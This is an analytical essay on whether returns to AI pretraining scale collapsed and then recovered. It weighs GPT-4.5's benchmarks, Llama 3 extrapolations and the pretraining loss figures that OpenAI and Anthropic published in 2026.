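The more likely the missing model was to exist if returns to pretraining were healthy, the more strongly its absence suggests that they had collapsed. Suppose an observer gave it a 10% chance of appearing by August 2025 if returns were healthy and a 1% chance if they had collapsed. Its absence then raises the odds of a collapse by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). An observer who expected a hundredfold model every two years might have put the first chance at 70%, in which case the odds rise by a factor of 3.3 (0.99/0.30). Such differences in expectation may explain much of the disagreement about whether scaling had ended, since some people had expected GPT-5 within eight months of GPT-4.

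Given the shortage of chips, even 10% was a generous estimate. The absence of a hundredfold successor in mid-2025 was therefore almost no evidence that returns had shrunk. It did count against the idea that OpenAI could keep scaling up a hundredfold every two years, which You's arithmetic had already made doubtful.

GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025, when the 4.5-fold annual rate would have implied 19 times GPT-4's compute. Its central estimate is ten times, and the range of roughly 4 to 34 times includes 19. At the same rate, GPT-5 would have used about 38 times GPT-4's compute, but it probably used 2.4 times. Uncertainty about dates cannot account for a shortfall that large, so GPT-5's size needs an explanation, even though the absence of a hundredfold model does not.

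From about the spring of 2026, the lack of a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would also have begun to count as evidence of an unusually long gap. Astra came out that September, when the same growth rate implied about 190 times GPT-4's compute. Astra used roughly 37 to 150 times GPT-4's compute, which was below that pace but far closer to it than GPT-5 had been.

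## What GPT-4.5 shows about returns to scale

GPT-4.5 is the clearest test of returns to pretraining from this period. OpenAI trained it with an estimated ten times GPT-4's compute and released it without the reasoning training the company was already giving other models. Some observers concluded that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains, while others found the model about as good as a tenfold increase in compute should make it.

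### Release, reception and withdrawal

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented the model on February 27 as a research preview for developers and Pro subscribers. OpenAI called it "our largest and best model for chat yet" and promised broader knowledge, a better grasp of what users want, more emotional intelligence and fewer invented facts, but not better reasoning. Altman warned in a post quoted in *On GPT-4.5* that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

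LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The output price was ten times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares percentage scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published. GPQA tests science, AIME tests mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The scores for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, are from its highest effort setting.

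| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 54 | 71 | 65 | 80 |
| AIME 2024 | 9 | 37 | 16 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 31 | 38 | 49 | 61 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests. It also beat Sonnet at science and mathematics but lost at coding, although Sonnet was trained with only about an eighth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute. The reasoning model scored highest on all three tests, and *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its price at about a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's. Of the improvements promised for GPT-4.5, broader knowledge had the most support. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of facts about people.

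Many users were unimpressed. An early review summarized in TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025) found no meaningful improvement in code or mathematics. That judgment is too harsh given the AIME scores. In a poll on X, voters compared GPT-4's and GPT-4.5's answers to five humorous prompts and preferred GPT-4's on four of them. The poll is a poor test of a model's abilities, but it suggests that the effect of ten times more compute was hard to see in casual use.

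People compare GPT-4.5's gains with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but they also disagree about how clear those earlier gains were. The same review described GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 as equally diffuse, with few concrete examples at the time. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* describes it as a step change, because GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks and turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. It attributes the disappointment with GPT-4.5 mainly to the many improved models that OpenAI had released in between, which made the new model's improvement less visible.

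Fortune (2025) reported at launch that GPT-4.5 had never shown an across-the-board step change, and that OpenAI therefore seemed to have chosen a name that suggested only an incremental improvement. Under OpenAI's informal convention, however, a half step in the name corresponds to a tenfold increase in compute. Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", arguing that nobody cared about it and that Altman then stopped talking about imminent superintelligence. That judgment is about demand and publicity, which scaling laws do not predict.

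About six weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI launched the much cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers. It did so in July 2025.

### The Llama 3 extrapolation

To judge whether GPT-4.5 was as good as its size implied, one needs a forecast of what ten times more compute should bring. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* derives one from Meta's models:

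1. It takes the eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so the analysis assumes that training methods hardly changed and that differences in compute explain the differences in score.
2. It fits benchmark scores to pretraining compute.
3. It puts GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the estimate used here, and GPT-4.5 at ten times that.
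4. It reads off the score that the Llama trend gives for 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and compares it with GPT-4.5's real score.

The analysis finds GPT-4.5 "on track with, if not beating, the pre-training trends". The extrapolation is fairly short because GPT-4.5's assumed compute is only 6.6 times that of the largest Llama model.

A second version of the forecast starts from GPT-4's score and adds the gain expected from two years of growth in effective compute. If better methods multiply effective compute by four each year, they multiply it by 16 over two years. Combined with ten times more hardware compute, the increase is 160-fold, which gives nearly the same forecast. But a 160-fold increase is 2.2 orders of magnitude, and only one of those comes from the larger run. Even if GPT-4.5 was exactly on trend, better methods would account for more than half of its advantage over GPT-4. Toby Ord asks what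 additional chips achieve, and the answer should include only the smaller share that came from scale.

The eight Llama models differ in more than pretraining compute. Meta made the two smallest, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, partly by pruning and distilling larger ones, so they score higher than their own compute would explain. This flattens the fitted line and makes the forecast for GPT-4.5 easier to meet. Llama 3.3 is the same size as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and differs mainly in its post-training.

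The forecast is also harder to meet because Meta overtrained the smaller Llama model. It trained the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models on about 15 trillion tokens each, far more than is compute-optimal for the smaller one. Enlarging an overtrained model lowers its loss quickly. With the corrected constants for DeepMind's scaling law, reducible loss falls by 44% per tenfold increase in compute between these two models, compared with 34% when a developer splits compute optimally between model size and training data.

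It is also unclear whether one company's trend applies to another's models. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates provide a check based on a wider set of models. By these estimates, GPT-4.5 performed like a typical model trained with less than a third as much compute, which is well below trend. But the largest Llama model also scored somewhat low for its size, so a trend line through it predicts lower scores for GPT-4.5. This evidence is not decisive either, since both the benchmark method and the hardware estimate could be well off.

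Whether GPT-4.5 appears above or below trend also depends on the benchmark. On GPQA, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 32.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 51.1% for the 405-billion-parameter model. A straight line through these scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, reaches 59% at GPT-4.5's estimated compute. Codesota's *GPT-4.5 Preview* lists a score of 69.5%, slightly less than OpenAI's own figure but well above the line. On MMLU, the Llama models scored 73.0% and 88.6%, and the same method gives 95%, but GPT-4.5 scored 90.8%. Scores usually flatten as they approach 100%, so a straight line overestimates them there.

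Post-training also complicates the comparison, because all these scores come from finished models. A reader of the analysis commented that post-training had become more effective over the years, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks developers care about. Separating its effect from pretraining's would require access to the base models. GPT-4.5's compute is also uncertain. At the top of its estimated range, 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the GPQA line reaches 65% instead of 59%, and GPT-4.5's lead over it shrinks by more than half.

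The extrapolation is good evidence that returns to scale did not collapse, because a model that had gained nothing from its extra compute would be unlikely to have scored so well on GPQA. But the extrapolation is too imprecise to show whether returns fell by a smaller amount, such as a third.

### Ord's reply and the answer to it

Ord disputed that GPT-4.5 was on trend, and he doubted that OpenAI thought it was. In an online exchange, he pointed to the leaks about the company's disappointment, the low-key announcement and the model's quick withdrawal. Defenders of GPT-4.5 argue that people compared it with versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had spent two years improving through post-training. Ord replied that if OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same improvements, then ten times more pretraining added little on top of them. He also asked why, if it did not, a company would neglect the most expensive system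 it had ever built.

OpenAI's system card describes post-training methods for GPT-4.5 similar to those used for GPT-4o, so comparing the two models is reasonably fair. The table shows that GPT-4.5 gained 17 points on GPQA, 28 on AIME and 7 on SWE-bench Verified. These gains are not small, especially since GPT-4.5 had only about 5.5 times GPT-4o's estimated compute. But GPT-4.5 did not have the large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that put o3 so far ahead of GPT-4o.

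The main counter-reply is that much of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-4.5 with o1, o3-mini and later o3, which, unlike GPT-4.5, had reasoning training. Such a comparison measures the value of that training more than that of scale. A fair test would compare reasoning models built on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, but OpenAI never released one built on GPT-4.5. Ord responded that if OpenAI held back because such a model would have used too much compute or been too slow for users, these are serious drawbacks of larger models.

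Ord is right about that if the question is whether larger runs were a good investment. But neither high costs nor OpenAI's turn to reinforcement learning shows that pretraining had improved the model less than before. As Ord's opponent in the exchange pointed out, OpenAI had hardly begun to scale up reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's public statements were also inconsistent. *On GPT-4.5* reports Ord's objection that the company said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, although it was the largest OpenAI had ever trained and staff had placed it at the frontier of unsupervised learning during the launch. OpenAI's safety assessment gives some support to the claim that it was not a frontier model, because the company rated the risk from its cybersecurity skills and autonomy as low, while it had rated its reasoning models as medium.

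GPT-4.5's SWE-bench score is weak evidence for returns to scale. Ord's opponent said that it was ten times GPT-4's, which seemed to show a large practical gain from pretraining. Ord replied that GPT-4 had required entirely new benchmarks, while GPT-4.5 had gained about half the range of one. GPT-4o had already reached 31% on SWE-bench with perhaps twice GPT-4's compute, so most of the increase came before GPT-4.5 and probably from better training methods.

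Ord and his opponent largely agreed on the scaling law itself. Ord said he had no reason to think the loss had gone off trend, but he claimed that a lower loss had become less useful. He imagined a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes, whose predictions would keep improving while its practical abilities did not. He argued that GPT-4 had already learned from most of the best text, and that adding more Reddit comments would not help much. His opponent found this defensible for ordinary web text but not for scaling in general, since developers can also add better data.

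### GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's code

In November 2026, Pachocki published a measure that avoids the problem of post-training. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI tested 13 of its base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Kaplan says pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. GPT-4.5's developers also preferred pretraining loss to benchmarks, and Weights & Biases reports that they think even a small improvement in loss can change a model's behavior disproportionately.

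thezvi points out that in these data the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while GPT-4.5's loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. On this measure, OpenAI's largest run of the period produced a better base model than GPT-4o or even GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 as a product. If larger runs had stopped lowering the loss, GPT-4.5's loss would have been close to that of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

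It is harder to say whether the loss fell as much as it should have. With the corrected constants, a tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4 should remove 34% of the reducible loss, and a 5.5-fold increase over GPT-4o should remove 26%. GPT-4o is the better comparison because OpenAI pretrained it only months apart from GPT-4.5, with similar methods, whereas methods improved for two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. But GPT-4o's compute is estimated from benchmark scores. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put the expected reduction anywhere from 15 to 36%.

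Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the scaling law's exponent. Suppose GPT-4.5 removed exactly 34% of GPT-4's reducible loss. If it used ten times GPT-4's compute, the exponent is 0.18, as the corrected constants predict. If it used about four times, the low end of the estimated range, the exponent is 0.28, and returns were much better than expected. If it used about 33 times, the high end, the exponent is 0.12, and returns were much worse than expected.

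The calculation also needs the irreducible loss for this particular code, which constants fitted to other text do not provide. Suppose the loss fell from 1.00 to 0.95. If the irreducible loss is 0.85, the reducible part fell by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10, which would be normal for a tenfold step. If the irreducible loss is 0.70, the reducible part fell by only a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25, which would be about half the normal drop.

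OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which adds another uncertainty. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has about 5% higher loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart understates how much GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4o should be unaffected. According to thezvi, OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

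Ord has objected to testing on code, because recent models train on more of it and so may improve on the test without improving in general. For GPT-4.5, the test may instead understate general improvement, since its training data reportedly lacked code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested how much the type of text matters, using 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Their base models' losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly, and the results hardly changed with the type of text used. A model trained on an unusual mix of data could still be an exception.

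The same study is relevant to Ord's nursery-rhyme argument. Ivanov predicted each finished model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its base model's loss and its release date, and the two explained 90% of the variation. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, about twice as fast. Much of the remaining improvement coincided with better base models, so a lower loss still seems to have helped after reasoning training. If the same was true at OpenAI, a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 would probably have been better than one given the same training on GPT-4o's base, though far more expensive to run.

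## What happened when pretraining improved again in 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models mostly from prices, speeds and benchmark scores. On November 22, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI base models, and on December 4 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures. Both were contributing to a debate about whether AI companies should agree on limits tied to loss. Their figures show how much the base models improved while training compute hardly grew, and how that changed in 2026.

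### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) relays the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The table's figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from thezvi's description of the chart.

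| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Close to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi dates the recovery to GPT-5.3. The early gains were small, since GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. About four-fifths of the drop in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came after GPT-5.5.

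### METR's fit

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. With t as the release date in years and T as the date of the break, the fit is

loss = a − 0.022 × t before the break

loss = a − 0.022 × T − 0.156 × (t − T) after it

The second slope is 7.1 times the first. The fit leaves out the internal model, whose loss is lower still.

The ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The first slope depends heavily on GPT-3.5, because most of the fall before 2026 came between that model and GPT-4. The second slope depends on a few models released within about nine months. Release dates also lag behind training by varying amounts, which can make progress look more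 sudden than it was.

### Whether the change is real

The change of tokenizer could explain part of the artifact that Ord suspects and thezvi doubts. If the newer tokenizer splits code into 5% fewer tokens, correcting for it would raise the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by about 0.05. That would add about 0.016 a year to the slope over the three years before the break and reduce the ratio from seven to about four, so the break would be smaller but still present.

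The training recipe can also affect the measurement. According to 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's argument, a developer can change the loss by altering how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, without changing how well the model performs after reinforcement learning. A mismatch between the formats of the test and training data has a similar effect. Either could explain a sudden shift between two models, but would not easily explain a steady fall across several.

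Newer models may also do better because they have read more recent code that uses the same software libraries as the test. GPT-5.2 is evidence against this, because its loss was still close to GPT-4's even though its knowledge cutoff was eleven months later than GPT-5.1's.

A larger share of code in the training text is harder to rule out. Ivanov's finding that the type of text hardly matters is fairly solid for open models, since he corrected for differences between tokenizers and used only text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. But his sample contains none of OpenAI's closed models, so OpenAI could still have changed its mix of text substantially in 2026. Raschka expects further pretraining gains from unglamorous work that includes choosing how much code to train on. Training on more code would improve the model for programmers, but the test would exaggerate how much the model had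 improved at everything else.

### Anthropic's loss over the same years

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that Anthropic also tests its models on its own code, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The values below come from 机器之心. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
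| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Three unreleased internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

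Anthropic's curve also has a flat stretch, but a much shorter one than OpenAI's. The three Sonnet models had the same loss for eight months, probably because they shared a base model. The stretch might have been even shorter if Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Opus. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly moved for the 19 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

Between March 2023 and early 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by 11%, while OpenAI's fell by less than 1% from GPT-4 to o3. Anthropic's then fell by another 10% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. Techkoll reports METR's observation that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Part of the early difference may be Anthropic catching up, if Claude 1 was a weaker base model than GPT-4.

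From mid-2024 to early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their main products on base models that did not improve. Shared causes such as small clusters, high serving costs and the appeal of post-training could explain this. But those causes do not explain why OpenAI's main models stayed at the same loss through the rest of 2025 while Anthropic's improved. The failed or disappointing pretraining work reported at OpenAI and the company's decision to retire GPT-4.5 better explain that difference.

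The speed-up in 2026 was also weaker at Anthropic. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. That comparison favors a speed-up because it sets an unreleased model against released ones. Fable 5.2's loss was 0.013 lower than Mythos Preview's, a fall of 0.02 to 0.03 a year, which is hardly faster than the earlier rate.

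### How loss can stay flat while methods improve

Loss can stay flat while researchers keep finding better methods, because a developer can use a more efficient method to reach the same loss at a lower cost instead of to lower the loss. OpenAI probably did this with GPT-4o, which matched GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code, sold for a sixth of GPT-4's output price and, by Erdil's estimate, was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

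Informal knowledge tests suggest that GPT-5.2 came from a new pretraining run, yet its loss was about the same as GPT-4o's. If better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of three each year, the rate Ord cites, they cut it by a factor of 5.7 over 19 months. At that rate, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4o's loss with 2.4 times fewer parameters and 2.4 times fewer tokens. With the same compute as GPT-4o, the better methods would have cut the reducible loss by 27%.

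Another possible explanation for GPT-5.2 is that OpenAI's new methods were not yet working. OpenAI charged 40% more for GPT-5.2's output than for GPT-5.1's, which is weak evidence that the newer model was not cheaper to run. The loss figures cannot show which explanation is right unless we also know how much compute each run used.

### Larger runs on new hardware

The new data centers arrived at about the right time to explain the break. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* includes a forecast that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when companies would complete 1-gigawatt sites such as Abilene. Abilene was growing quickly in the months around the break, and GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest run to date.

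Scale alone does not explain the size of the fall, however. GPT-4.5 used about 5.5 times GPT-4o's estimated compute, and its loss was 0.028 lower. GPT-6 Astra used perhaps 4 to 15 times GPT-4.5's compute, and GPT-6.2 Astra probably used a similar amount. Even a 15-fold increase is only 1.6 times as large as a 5.5-fold one on a logarithmic scale, so with diminishing returns it should have lowered the loss by less than

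1.6 × 0.028 ≈ 0.045

The loss fell by 0.115. OpenAI would have needed over a thousand times GPT-4.5's compute to produce that drop by scale alone. Either GPT-4.5 got less from its compute than a sound run would have, or OpenAI's methods and data improved a great deal afterward, or, more likely, both.

A comparison of only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra shows no sign that progress per unit of compute had slowed. By OpenAI's naming convention, GPT-4 used about ten times GPT-3.5's compute, and its loss was 0.08 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra used an estimated 37 to 150 times GPT-4's compute, and its loss was another 0.149 lower. That is a fall of 0.07 to 0.095 for each tenfold increase in compute, about the same as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three and a half years of better methods contributed to this, so it does not show that returns to scale alone held up.

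### Two years of stored research

gw explains the break mainly by OpenAI's own history. Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a base model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI first fixed its pretraining problems, then applied two years of ordinary research by people, and then used chips that had accumulated in the meantime for several larger runs in quick succession. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for at least one.

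gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It fits the leaks about Shallotpeat and Garlic, and it explains why the break is so much sharper at OpenAI than at Anthropic. The chart also fits it in part. If Spud was the base of GPT-5.5, the stored research brought OpenAI's loss back to GPT-4.5's level, probably in a cheaper model, and the larger runs that followed did most of the rest.

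On this account, unlike on METR's straight line, loss should soon fall more slowly again, because stored research and spare chips can be used only once. There is no sign of that yet, since the internal model of November 2026 has a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Pachocki expects more large advances, possibly in 2027, and according to overfeed.news, he associates further transformative abilities with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

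### Better methods without larger runs

Anthropic's figures are the best evidence that pretraining can improve without a jump in scale. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That threshold is less than five times GPT-4's compute and about half the central estimate for GPT-4.5. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many took far less, and that outsiders often overestimate the size of the company's runs. So the pause in the growth of training compute had not clearly ended at Anthropic in 2026, even though its base models had become much better.

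Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心, he also makes the stronger claim that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Anthropic has been asking for lower compute thresholds in regulation, which gives it a reason to stress how little compute its models need.

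These figures allow only a rough estimate of the rate of progress in methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Fable 5.2 stayed below 10²⁶, it used at most three times as much, and by the corrected scaling law, tripling compute removes 18% of the reducible loss. The loss fell by 0.042. Scale alone could explain that drop only if 84% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss were reducible, which is implausible for a model of that size.

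The estimate then depends on how much of the loss really was reducible:

| Share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss that was reducible | Compute needed for the same fall with unchanged methods | Share due to methods, if compute tripled | Progress in methods per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 times | 2.5 times | 1.7-fold |
| 30% | 47 times | 16 times | About 5-fold |

The earlier published estimates of three- and fourfold a year are within this range. If Fable 5.2 used less than the maximum, methods improved faster than the table shows. Progress at three- or fourfold a year would not be an acceleration, and would suggest instead that developers changed how they used their gains in 2026.

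### AI help with research

By 2026 AI systems were also doing part of the research at these companies, which could have sped up pretraining. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

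METR attributes 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips also speed up the work. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

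If AI made researchers four times as productive while the number of chips stayed the same, progress would be 2.1 times as fast. If the number of chips also quadrupled, progress would be four times as fast.

Nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that Anthropic's models began improving faster because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived there late. That may well explain Anthropic's benchmark scores, but it cannot explain why pretraining loss fell faster, because reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss. The loss figures are not strong evidence for AI help either. If AI help were the main cause, we would expect a clear break in the loss trend at Anthropic, where METR found a speed-up, but the break there is slight. AI probably contributed to the fall at both companies, but it probably does not explain why OpenAI's was so abrupt.

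### Why benchmark scores show no matching break

Broad measures of ability did not rise faster when OpenAI's loss suddenly fell. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index changes pace in early 2026. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 149 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 19 months later, a gain of about 17 points a year. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's figure of 16.6 points a year for the leading reasoning models, although the two indexes are not on exactly the same scale. OpenAI's models thus improved at an ordinary pace while their loss fell by 0.14. Earlier, o3 had gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

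On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation that Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in the quality of their base model and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Both indexes let a model use many output tokens, so either a better base model or better use of tokens raises its score. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens until 2025 and more from better base models afterward, which kept overall progress fairly steady. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

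The hypothesis fits earlier claims by Epoch AI and Ord, which suggested that reinforcement learning's contribution should have slowed around when pretraining recovered. It also gives some support to Ord's view that lowering loss now brings less benefit than it once did. Kaplan takes a middle position, calling loss a "lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

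### How large the models of 2026 are

Developers have disclosed little about the size of these models, and most figures in circulation are estimates.

| Model | What the developer has disclosed | What outsiders have estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 | Apparently neither parameters nor training compute | No firm estimate |
| Claude Mythos | No parameter count | About five times as large as earlier Claude models, inferred from its price |
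| Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 | Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP | No firm estimate |
| GPT-5.5 | No parameter count | About 4.7 trillion total parameters (range 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion), from a test of factual knowledge |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's largest run, on over 100,000 GPUs | 0.8 to 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, calculated from the chips |

Anthropic's statement does not name the models it covers, so Mythos may be an exception. At Nesov's ratio for a model with one parameter in eight active, the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 370 billion active parameters and 3 trillion total parameters on 45 trillion tokens. A Claude model could have more active and total parameters than GPT-4 and still stay under the limit.

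### How earlier forecasts turned out

Epoch AI correctly predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, after GPT-5 had used less. Even the lowest estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is nearly four times the central estimate for GPT-4.5.

It is unclear whether Josh You's forecast that the first pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would not come until 2027 was right. If Astra trained for six months in 16-bit arithmetic, its training used about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. In that case, the forecast was wrong by a few months if nearly all of that compute went to pretraining, but still right if half went to reinforcement learning.

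Erdil gave an 80% chance that most leading models of early 2025 would have more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 almost certainly did, but the evidence on GPT-5 conflicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was cheap enough to train that it may have been smaller. Most leading models probably passed GPT-4's size about a year later than he forecast. He also gave a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. That forecast is holding so far, as the central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 2.6 times GPT-4's reported size.

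Ord expected companies to return to pretraining for whatever gains remained, and they did. But his forecast that AI progress would slow slightly during 2026 looks wrong so far. METR sees no break in the trend of the capability indexes, and nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic has accelerated enough to catch up with OpenAI and take the lead.
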